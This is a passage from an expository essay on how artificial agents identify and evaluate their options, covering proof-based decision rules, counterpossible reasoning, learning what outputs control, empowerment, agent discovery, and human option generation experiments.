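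To apply the rule, the agent has to know whether S proves a sentence, however long the proof. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will eventually stop. A program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one will stop only if a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether there is one. The agent then takes whatever action S proves to be best, provided that S assigns a utility to every action. Slepnev regards this as a definition of the best choice in a deterministic world, and doesn't want to apply it to worlds where some actions have no provable utility, as often happens in games between unlike players.

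The rule can make a safety precaution dangerous. Suppose our robot is at the top of some stairs and one of its outputs would send it over the edge. A cautious engineer might add "this robot never drives over the edge" to the axioms of S. The robot would immediately prove that it doesn't take that action, and the rule would then make it drive over the edge. Without the axiom, it would have given the action a low value.

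No real machine has a halting oracle. A machine that searches for proofs without a limit can never finish checking the opening rule, because failing to find a proof so far doesn't show that there isn't one. If it acts early, it may act on a spurious proof. If it stops at a fixed proof length, the rule may not fully protect it. The argument for the choice between 5 and 10 relied on combining a proof that taking 10 gives 10 with a proof that it gives 0. When world() does a long calculation before paying out, the proof that taking 10 gives 10 may be over the limit while a spurious proof that it gives 0 is under it, so the search finds no conflict. A higher limit would help in that case, but the designer has to choose the limit, and Slepnev notes that the agent can't derive it from the code of world().

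A reader suggested a more direct test, which would reject a conditional as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its "if" clause is false. Slepnev replied that adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this test. The test's results would therefore depend on how proofs are written in the system, which has nothing to do with what would happen if the agent took the $10.

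### Supposing the impossible

A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible. "If agent() returned 2" begins one when agent() returns 1, because what a given program returns on given inputs is a mathematical fact. Some counterpossibles make intuitive sense, and *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example from cryptography. Much of the internet's security depends on certain problems being hard to solve, and it would fail if P = NP, roughly the claim that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This conditional would still seem correct if someone proved that P ≠ NP. But in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "if P = NP, the internet's security would be unaffected" would then be just as true.

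One of their two attempts is the graph of computations. The other is a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches each action in turn for a proof that the action leads to that outcome, and it returns the first action for which it finds one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, it starts with a payoff of 3 and finds no proof for either action, since the two programs can't act differently. It then tries 2, finds a proof for cooperating, and cooperates.

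The procedure fails when it assesses another agent's options. Suppose High leads to 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. The system easily proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that *if* the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the best available action.

The order of the search protects the procedure when it assesses its own options, much as playing chicken does. If the system could prove that the procedure doesn't return some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then return either that action, contradicting the first proof, or another action proven to lead to the best outcome. So the procedure gets the best outcome it can prove attainable, although it too needs a halting oracle.

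The failure with the constant program matters to anyone listing another agent's options. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High. The test of control used earlier gives a reasonable answer for the program, which is that High is not an option. Changing the program's answer to High before it reaches world() would produce an outcome of 3, but nothing in the program compares High with Low.

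### When does an agent need counterpossibles?

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents can avoid the problem. Functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm recommended it. Kocurek points out that "the agent's decision algorithm" has two readings. If it means the particular function the agent in fact uses, that function could not have given a different result. If it means *whichever* function the agent uses, the result could have been different, because the agent might have used a different function. Similarly, the number of planets could have been odd, even though it is in fact 8 and 8 could not have been odd.

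Kocurek thinks the second reading is enough for the verdicts that the theory's defenders want, such as taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. It also suits people, who don't know exactly what their decision algorithm is. The first reading is needed only for an agent that is certain which function it uses and would remain certain even when supposing that the function recommended something else. Such certainty is rare among humans but less so among machines with access to their own source code. Slepnev's agent is an extreme case.

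This makes the problem smaller for people, but on the easier reading, a robot that supposes its program returned "wait" is supposing that it had a different program, and it has to decide which one. A program that waits because it assigns ringing a lower utility is a small change, while one that waits because the robot's battery is failing would come with other consequences that have nothing to do with whether waiting is a good idea.

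For agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek lists several theories. Some add impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones and rank them all by similarity to the actual world. Others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. Schwarz had objected that supposing something impossible could break the rules of probability. For example, if an agent supposes that A is both true and false, then A and "not A" each get a probability of 1, though their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent may mean something different by "not" than the theorist does, and that the rules of probability need to hold only for the theorist's "not".

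Kocurek proposes treating a counterpossible as a shift in the meaning of words. To evaluate "if agent() returned 10", we let "agent()" name some function that returns 10, leave the rest of the language unchanged, and see what world() returns. In the choice between 5 and 10, world() returns 10, which is the right answer, and the method uses no spurious proof.

But a sentence can be reinterpreted in many ways, and Kocurek accepts that it depends on context which ways are reasonable. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes looks better if we reinterpret "agent()" but not "agent2()", because the prediction then stays fixed. If we reinterpret both, taking only the opaque box looks better. Researchers have methods for discovering causal structure from data, but Kocurek notes that nothing comparable exists for dependencies like the one between "agent()" and "agent2()". One of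 Kocurek's suggestions is that artificial agents could learn which dependencies to assume by finding out which ones give them the most utility in typical situations.

Recent work hasn't settled the matter. Logicians are still proposing systems for counterpossibles, such as the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a more practical approach to agents that are learning to deal with one another. Game theory normally assumes that when one player considers a different policy, the other players' policies stay fixed. The paper replaces this assumption with an explicit account of how the players' policies are related, and defines an "embedded equilibrium" as one in which every player responds as well as it can given those relations. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium. However,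 the players have to agree on the method for evaluating what they would have done differently, whereas Nesov wanted the agent to derive the dependence from the code.

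## Learning which outputs an agent controls and what they do

Unlike Slepnev's agent, a real robot can't read the source code of its world, so it has to learn from experience what its outputs do. It also has to cope with outputs that do different things on different occasions.

### Choosing a gamble

Jeffrey had a second model, besides the one in which options are propositions, that can represent unreliable outputs. In it, a choice fixes the probabilities of several acts, exactly one of which the agent will perform. Schwarz illustrates this with a robot that can send a motor command for moving left. The robot has credence 0.2 that something will interfere, which could be a slippery floor or a glass wall in the way. "Move left" can't be one of its options, for the same reason that "eat a blueberry" couldn't be one of the walker's. On Jeffrey's second model, the robot's option is the gamble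 of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If moving left is worth 10 and staying put −5, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7.

Jeffrey treated learning in the same way. A glance at a cloudy sky may change someone's credence in rain to 0.7 without making her certain of anything. His rule for updating beliefs in such cases is now standard, but Schwarz says the parallel proposal about choices has been largely forgotten.

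Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about the proposal, but he asks where the 0.8 comes from. If the robot learns that the floor is probably slippery, its option may become a gamble with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, even though it would send exactly the same command. A programmer could build in a formula:

P(move left) = P(no wall, dry floor) + 0.5 × P(no wall, slippery floor)

With credences of 0.65 for a dry floor and no wall, 0.3 for a slippery floor and no wall, and 0.05 for a wall, the formula gives 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8. The robot can revise these credences but not the formula. If a wheel wore down and the command began to fail on dry floors too, the robot would keep using the same formula. Schwarz objects that a robot should be able to find out for itself when a command works.

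### Learning what follows from a label

His solution uses the primitive labels that he proposed for cases like the marksman's. Suppose L is the electrical signal that normally moves the robot left. Schwarz adds a label, L\*, to the things to which the robot assigns probabilities. L\* stands for L only in the sense that choosing L\* reliably produces L. It doesn't describe the signal or imply anything about where the robot will go, so it is logically compatible with moving left, moving right and staying put. Everything the robot believes about the effects of L is in its conditional probabilities, such as its credence that it will move left given L\*. It can learn these as follows:

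1. The robot's deliberation selects L\*, and the robot becomes certain of L\*.
2. This produces the signal L.
3. The robot observes whether it has moved left.
4. It adjusts its credence that it will move left the next time it chooses L\*.

Schwarz notes that AI programs commonly represent actions in roughly this way. He also thinks a full account would need a separate label for each time, because what happens when the robot chooses L\* now is only evidence about what will happen when it chooses L\* later.

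He doesn't say how strong that evidence is, but a simple statistical model can supply an answer. Assume that L moves the robot left with a fixed but unknown chance θ, and that the trials are independent. The robot starts with a uniform prior, which means that it treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, its credence that the next trial will succeed is

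(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any trials this is 1/2. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the robot's probability density for θ is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)², which has mean 9/12 = 0.75. After 80 successes in 100 trials the credence is 81/102, or about 0.79, which is closer to the observed rate of 0.8 because the prior matters less after more trials.

The robot can also keep separate counts for different conditions. Suppose that, of the 10 trials, all 7 on a dry floor succeeded but only 1 of the 3 on a wet floor did. The formula gives 8/9, or about 0.89, for dry floors and 2/5, or 0.4, for wet ones. If the robot's credence that the floor is wet today is 0.5, its credence that L will move it left is 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.64. This is a Jeffrey gamble, but the robot derived it from its own experience and can revise both the rates and its beliefs about the floor.

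Assuming a fixed chance causes trouble when an ability disappears. Suppose the command has worked 80 times in 100 and then the wheel seizes. After ten failures, the formula still gives a chance of 81/112, or about 0.72. If the command had worked 8 times in 10 before the same ten failures, the formula would give 9/22, or about 0.41. The more experienced robot therefore takes longer to detect that it can no longer move. A programmer could make recent trials count for more, but the right weighting depends on how often the robot's abilities change, which the robot would also have to learn.

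### Telling control from coincidence

An event can regularly follow a command without being one of its effects. Suppose the robot sends L only when a pedestrian approaches, so as to get out of the way. Pedestrians are approaching half the time. A neighbour's dog barks 90% of the time when one is approaching and 10% of the time otherwise. Compare what the robot observes under this policy with what it would observe if it tossed a coin to decide whether to send L:

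| | L only when a pedestrian approaches | L at random |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of barking when it sends L | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of barking when it doesn't | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of moving left when it sends L | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of moving left when it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

Under the original policy, the robot seems to control the dog as well as it controls its own wheels, since both probabilities are 0.8 higher when it sends L. When a coin picks the command, the command no longer depends on the pedestrians, and the difference in barking disappears. This has the same effect as Pearl's step of deleting the arrows into the act variable in a diagram, but the robot changes its actual behaviour. Schwarz suggests that his labels might explain why many people think a rational agent must treat its choices as interventions, though he leaves open whether they support that view.

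The robot cannot avoid the coin by comparing only the moments when a pedestrian is approaching, because it always sends L at those moments and has no other output to compare with L. A robot that always sends L has the same problem with everything it observes. It may see itself move left eight times out of ten without finding out whether it would have moved anyway, perhaps because the floor slopes. The robot therefore has to vary its outputs, and the variation must not depend on other things that affect the result.

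*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general procedure called leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether W directly affects V, an experimenter holds every other variable at some value, changes W, and checks whether the probabilities for V change. If they do under at least one setting of the other variables, W affects V directly. The procedure is reliable but can require many experiments. With eleven yes-or-no variables, the experimenter may have to check all 2⁹ = 512 settings of the other nine for each pair. An agent learning about itself usually can't set those other variables, because it has only its own outputs to work with, and some of those may be unsafe to try, such as the one that would send it down the stairs.

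### Babies who find out that they can move a mobile

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, returned to one of the earliest methods for studying how infants learn, in which a baby can make a mobile move by kicking. *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment* describes the design of such an experiment, also at Florida Atlantic University, with 16 babies aged three to four months. Each baby lay in a crib under a mobile made of two colourful blocks on a wooden arm, while seven infrared cameras recorded the positions of 16 markers on the baby's body 100 times a second.

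| Stage | Length | What moves the mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Still mobile | 2 minutes | Nothing |
| Moving mobile | 2 minutes | The experimenter, whatever the baby does |
| Tethered foot | 5–6 minutes | The baby, through strings attached to the sock on one foot |

The middle stage corresponds to the barking dog. A moving mobile might excite a baby into kicking more, so the kicking and the movement would go together even though the baby controlled nothing. Comparing the last two stages helps to separate the effect of this excitement from the effect of control. The experimenters also chose at random which foot to attach.

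Sloan and colleagues treat the baby, the brain and the environment as a single dynamical system. They report that a baby's sense of agency can emerge through a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. They also found that babies differ in how they respond to being connected to the mobile, which they suggest might help identify babies at risk.

They present this as an alternative to explanations based on reinforcement, in which the mobile's movement rewards kicking and so makes it gradually more frequent. *Making the World Behave*, a review of mobile studies, reports that computer simulations by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, the simpler explanation, could produce the extra movement without any representation of cause and effect. More kicking is therefore weak evidence that a baby knows what kicking does. The difference matters for the baby's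 option set because a reinforced habit only makes the baby more likely to kick, while a belief about the effect of kicking would also let the baby stop as soon as it wanted the mobile to be still. An experimenter could look for this ability by giving the baby a reason to prefer a still mobile.

A baby learns as much from pausing as from kicking. A baby who kicked constantly would see a mobile that never stopped, and would be in the same position as the robot that always sends L. The babies in *Infant Exploratory Learning* discovered the connection without anyone demonstrating it. Those who learned it seemed to explore with their feet the vertical space in which a movement would set off the mobile. As they did so, they came to move the hip and knee less in step than young babies normally prefer. So by exploring, a learner can discover unfamiliar combinations of movements as well as find out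 what the familiar ones do.

### A robot that works out the shape of its body

Engineers have built machines that choose their own experiments. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, used a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its program contained a description of the robot's parts but not of how they fitted together. The robot repeated three steps:

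1. It moved its joints and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It searched for models of its body that would have tilted in the same way in a simulation.
3. It looked for the movement about which the best models disagreed most, and tried that one next.

The last step saves effort. If two models predict the same tilt when a front leg moves but different tilts when a back leg moves, only moving the back leg can show which model is wrong. After 16 actions, the robot used its best model to plan how to walk forward. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

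This is faster than tossing coins, and it copes with injury better than our robot with its long record of successes. But the eight motors were on the program's list from the start, so the robot only had to discover what they did to its body, not that it had them.

### Empowerment

An agent that has learned what its outputs do can also ask how much choice they give it. Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2005, which they called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is a term from communication theory for the most information that a signal can carry. We can imagine the agent sending a message to its later self, where it can write only by acting and read only through its sensors. For a single action A and the next sensor reading S′:

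Empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the reading, measured in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions.

If a robot has four commands and each reliably leads to a different sensor reading, it can send any of four messages, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the commands lead to the same reading, only three messages are possible, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Using all four commands equally often would convey only 1.5 bits, because one reading would be twice as common as each of the others. To reach the maximum, the robot must produce each reading a third of the time. These probabilities are used only to calculate the capacity and, as *Empowerment* points out, do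 not govern how the agent actually behaves.

Empowerment is also lower when outputs are unreliable. Suppose the robot can only send L or do nothing, and doing nothing always leaves it where it is. If L always works, the robot's empowerment is 1 bit. If L works 80% of the time, it is about 0.62 bits, and if L works half the time, about 0.32. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same state.

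Empowerment measures an agent's range of choice better than the length of its list does. If an engineer gave one motor signal ten different labels, the robot's list would grow by nine entries but its empowerment would stay the same. The robot on the simulated doorstep had four outputs, but only one of them made any difference, so it had two distinguishable results and 1 bit of empowerment. However, the measure ignores how good or bad the results are, so a robot whose four outputs all made it fall downstairs would still have 2 bits if each fall ended in a different place.

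The modeller must specify several things before calculating empowerment, including which later facts count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor leaves out the bell and the arm, a robot that can only ring or wait has zero empowerment.

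Definitions also differ in whether the agent may react to what it sees along the way. The original definition covers sequences of actions fixed in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose our robot has two turns and wants to end up exactly one square to the left, and L works 80% of the time. If it must commit in advance, its best plan is to send L once and then wait, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If it can look after the first turn and send L again only when the first attempt failed, it succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

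In either version, the modeller also supplies the list of actions. The calculation can show that an output on the list is useless or duplicates another, but not that an output is missing.

### Finding the agent from data

The other methods have the same limit. Schwarz says that a complete model of an agent must specify its control states, and he stipulates that each has exactly one label. The robot that learned what L does already had the label L\*. This isn't a serious problem for most machines, since the engineer can get the list of outputs from the wiring. Identifying the outputs is harder for someone who comes across an unfamiliar system and doesn't know which part of it, if any, is choosing.

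Kenton and colleagues try to answer that from experiments. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for acting) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left most of the time and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left.

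The method needs a list of variables, in this case the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a "mechanism", the rule that determines how it depends on the others. The experimenter then:

1. changes one mechanism at a time and finds that the mouse's rule for choosing responds to changes in the ice and in the placing of the cheese;
2. makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, and finds that the mouse no longer responds to the ice, so its position was only a means to something else;
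3. makes the mouse's choice ineffective, and finds that it no longer responds to the cheese either, so its responses were for the sake of what the choice led to.

The method classifies the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its purpose. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method always gives the right answer under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent maximises expected utility after any change the experimenter makes.

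This definition can put an agent's boundaries in surprising places. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would go on switching it in the same way, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. A machine-learning system that no longer learns after training usually isn't an agent by this definition, although its training process is. The definition also distinguishes Salamon's two versions of Joe. The Joe who runs the calculation would adapt if he learned that the payoffs had changed, but the Joe with the fixed table would not, unless we counted his designer as part of him.

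The method can also miss a boundary between agents. When a human and a robot have the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues describe this as an error, which arises because the case breaks one of their assumptions.

The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a manufacturer makes from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct.

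| Variables in the model | What the method identifies as the decision | What the decision is for |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | The blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | The thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | The blueprint | The right kind of thermometer |

They find each of these reasonable in its context. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the sharper criticism that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same model with or without mechanisms, and the method then finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

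The experiments also can't identify options that are missing from a variable's values. The mouse's choice has two values, left and right, so if the mouse could also have stayed in the middle, no experiment on these variables would reveal it. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to make sure that a variable's values cover every possible outcome. That is good advice, but following it means listing the mouse's options beforehand. The experiments can then show which variable the mouse controls and what it uses that variable for.

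### Does agency depend on a frame?

Perhaps there is no boundary to find until someone chooses a way of looking at the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of a system's agency is relative to a "reference frame", which is a set of commitments that the observer has to make first. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each requires such a commitment:

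- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' admission that their results depend on the choice of variables.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
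- It adapts to its inputs. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we count only changes to the rule.

They call the argument philosophical and offer no formal proof. It is convincing about the boundary, and the choice of boundary changes the option set. If the boundary encloses only the robot's program, the outputs are signals, and the robot can still output L when a wheel has seized, because the wheel is part of the environment. If the boundary encloses the robot's whole body, the outputs are movements, and the seized wheel removes one of them. If it also encloses a stick the robot is holding, touching a distant bell may count as an output.

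But once we have chosen a boundary, experiments can settle what depends on what. Whichever frame we use, sending L has no effect on a seized wheel and doesn't cause the dog to bark. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also discuss choosing frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour. A purpose can also narrow the choice. If we want outputs that the robot can select directly, we have a good reason to draw the boundary where its program ends, because other things can interfere after that point. Schwarz's control states are outputs of roughly this kind.

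### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that succeeds often enough at many different goals, including goals with several steps, must have learned what its actions do, however its designers built or trained it. This result might seem to make all this less of a problem.

Their proof gives a method for extracting this knowledge from the agent's behaviour. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and its action reveals which way is more likely to work. Suppose our robot chooses between two bets on how many of ten uses of L will succeed. If L works 80% of the time, "at least 8" is a better bet than "at most 7", since the probabilities are about 0.68 and 0.32, but "at most 8" is a better bet than "at least 9". The robot's preference therefore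 switches at 8 out of 10, so we can infer that L works about 80% of the time.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate from this method differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.06. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.08. The guarantee is weak for rare results. When P is 0.01, the error could be as large as 0.014 even with δ = 0, so the agent might not have learned that the result is possible. An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

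Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agent on records of random actions, which met the need for varied outputs. The agent always failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but they could still recover what the actions did with a low average error. The error fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where it can't. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes knowledge of what its actions do, not that the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

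The theorem takes the set of actions as given. Richens and colleagues define an environment as a set of states, a set of at least two actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The method recovers those probabilities for every action in the set, but gives no information about actions outside it. Neither does the failure rate, because it compares the agent with a "best possible agent" that has to choose from the same set. Suppose our robot has a working arm, but its engineer left the arm command out of the set. The robot could then have a failure rate of zero and know exactly what its wheels do, even if it were beside a bell that its arm could reach.

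## Generating options the agent has not yet considered

Even if the engineer puts the arm command back, giving the robot every output it needs, ringing the bell is still not on its list. The robot has to roll up to the door, raise its arm and press the bell, which takes a long series of small signals. If it can send any of 10 signals at each step and the job takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that evaluated a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Many sequences end in the same place, so the robot's empowerment is much lower than if each led somewhere different, but someone still has to find the few worth comparing.

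People face the same problem whenever they decide what to cook. They could make thousands of dishes, and they think of perhaps three.

### Alternatives in the world or ideas in the mind

There is some dispute about what such a short list contains. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a view common in economics, that options are the alternatives available in the world. An economist who infers that readers prefer best-sellers to other books assumes that they were choosing among all those books. But a person picking a restaurant may not know every restaurant in town, so the set she chooses from must depend partly on her mind. One proposal is that the mind filters the alternatives in the world down to a smaller set. The abstract instead defends mentalism, the view that an option is a mental representation of a course of behaviour that can guide the agent's own action and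 that she takes to be feasible for herself.

Mentalism and the filter view differ when someone is wrong about what she can do. Jane, at the station, does not yet know that a thief has taken her bike. Riding it home is not an available alternative, and a filter only removes alternatives, so it could never leave this one on her list. Yet she may well decide to ride home and walk over to the rack. Mentalism explains this easily, because she has the idea of riding home and thinks she can do it. The abstract mentions both misapprehension and imagination as sources of options. Its example is a painter who thinks up a new picture rather than selecting it from things she finds around her. A defender of the filter could reply that painting that picture was possible all along, but the same reply does not work for riding the stolen bike home.

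Mentalism has more trouble with an option that nobody has thought of. If a diner has never heard of the best restaurant in town, mentalism says that eating there is not one of her options. That is the right result for predicting where she will go, and it means that an economist can't infer from her choice whether she would prefer that restaurant. But, like the view that "could" is only a label, mentalism implies that a guidebook would create this option for her rather than help her discover it. Mentalism is therefore a good account of subjective options, but it can't replace an account of objective ones. Some of its options also can't be used directly in an expected-utility calculation, because someone may believe that an act is feasible without being certain of it, as with fording the creek.

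Mentalism does explain why the list is finite, since a mind can only form so many representations. The abstract also uses it to distinguish two reasons someone may never become a doctor. She may lack the information to imagine doing so, or she may be able to imagine it but believe that people like her can't, in which case more information about medical schools may not help. According to the abstract, if someone can represent a course of action and it still isn't one of her options, it must be because she judged it infeasible. This seems too strong, because the action may never have come to mind, and she might have judged it feasible if it had.

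### The cost of considering more options

A longer list of options takes longer to evaluate. Morris, Phillips and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simulation in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. Each simulated agent has 1,000 possible actions, and each action has two kinds of value. The first is a cached value, an average of how good the action has been in the past, which the agent can look up without using any time. The second is the action's value in the present situation, which takes one unit of time to work out. Steak, for example, may have a high cached value but be a terrible choice for a vegetarian guest. Performing an action takes 25 units, and the agent has 1,025 units in total.

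The agent selects the K actions with the highest cached values, works out what each is worth now, and performs the best one. If K is 1, it skips the evaluation and acts on habit. The table gives approximate results, assuming that cached and current values have a correlation of 0.5 and that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Actions considered | Average value of each choice | Choices it has time for | Total |
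|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 41 | 66 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 34 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.2 |

Evaluating every possible action gives the best single choice but by far the worst total result. In the simulations, the best number of actions to consider was between 2 and 12 when the correlation between cached and actual values was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When the correlation was perfect, the agent did best by acting on habit, because its cached values were always right. Picking the short list at random worked much worse than picking it by cached value. With only 20 possible actions and a high penalty for acting, evaluating all of them came close to the best policy, which fits the common-sense advice to think hard about an important decision with few alternatives.

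The exact numbers depend on how much time Morris and colleagues assigned to each step, including their assumption that looking up a cached value takes none. They also gave the agent its 1,000 actions and an accurate cached value for each. The agent would have no cached value for an action it had never performed, so this method can shorten a list of actions but can't add new ones.

### What comes to people's minds

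Handball players have very little time to think of options. In experiments on option generation, a researcher shows players an attack and asks what the player with the ball could do. Johnson and Raab's *Take The First* (2003) models how a player's strategy affects the options he generates and the one he chooses. The take-the-first heuristic is meant for familiar situations that have no fixed set of options. A player using it thinks of only two or three options and picks one of the first. Raab and Johnson's *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies* (2007) followed players of various skill levels for two years and used eye-tracking to study how they searched.

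Taking the first option is sensible only if good options come to mind first. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier work, including Johnson and Raab's, had shown that people generate good options, but had mostly explained this by how people search their memories. To test whether the options' past value also plays a part, they ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed everything that had come to mind, including dishes they had rejected at once, and rated each dish on how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the situation. The ratings came from 185 people.

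| | Above the midpoint for general liking | Above the midpoint for suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes that came to mind | 66% | 49% |
| Dishes that people chose | About the same | 85% |

So people mostly thought of foods they liked, then chose among them based on what their teeth could handle. A third experiment tested whether people were simply thinking of the foods they ate most often. How often they ate a food did affect whether it came to mind, but how much they generally liked it was a much better predictor.

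The weakness of these food experiments is that nobody knows which dishes a person could have thought of and didn't. Three further experiments used the months of the year instead. Participants first made 132 choices between pairs of months, each worth between 1 and 12 points, and so learned which months were valuable. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet; the best answer is May. The researchers told them that the points had nothing to do with this task, but months with more points still came to mind more often. In the first of the three experiments, the odds of coming to mind were about 40% higher for a 12-point month than for a 1-point month. Once people had thought of a month, its old points had no detectable effect on whether they chose it.

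That effect is real but modest, and it does not explain why the very worst months also came to mind more often than middling ones. In a later experiment with 1,787 people, the months carried losses instead of gains for half the participants, and that half showed no significant effect of value. All nine experiments relied on people's memory of what they had just been thinking.

In one experiment, 387 people were asked to name a dinner they would most want or least want. People looking for a bad meal were over six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for a good meal were to think of one they disliked. This suggests that liking is not just another feature to search by. If it were, people should have been able to reverse it as easily as a car buyer can switch from searching for cars under $20,000 to searching for cars over that price.

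The months experiment also provides a counterexample to mentalism's account of missing options. Everybody in the experiment could represent all twelve months and knew that any of them was a permitted answer, but people reported thinking of only some. They could have imagined the other months and did not judge them infeasible.

### Learning that there is another act

Once an agent has found a new act, by whatever means, it has to fit that act into its beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian learning covers how an agent should redistribute its credences when it learns that a possibility it had already considered is true or false. But it does not cover the robot's case, because the robot had no credence about what ringing would lead to.

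Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build a theory of such discoveries. Savage's framework starts with states, but theirs starts with the acts and outcomes the agent knows of and defines a state by the outcome each act would lead to. Two acts with two possible outcomes give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third act gives 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

Say the robot knows only of pushing and waiting, and cares only whether it gets in. Once it notices the bell, its credences might change like this:

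| Would pushing get it in? | Would waiting get it in? | Credence before | Ringing would work | Ringing wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| No | No | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Karni and Vierø prove that under their axioms the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same. Here the old states together still cover every possibility, so their probabilities don't change, and each row's two new numbers add up to the old one.

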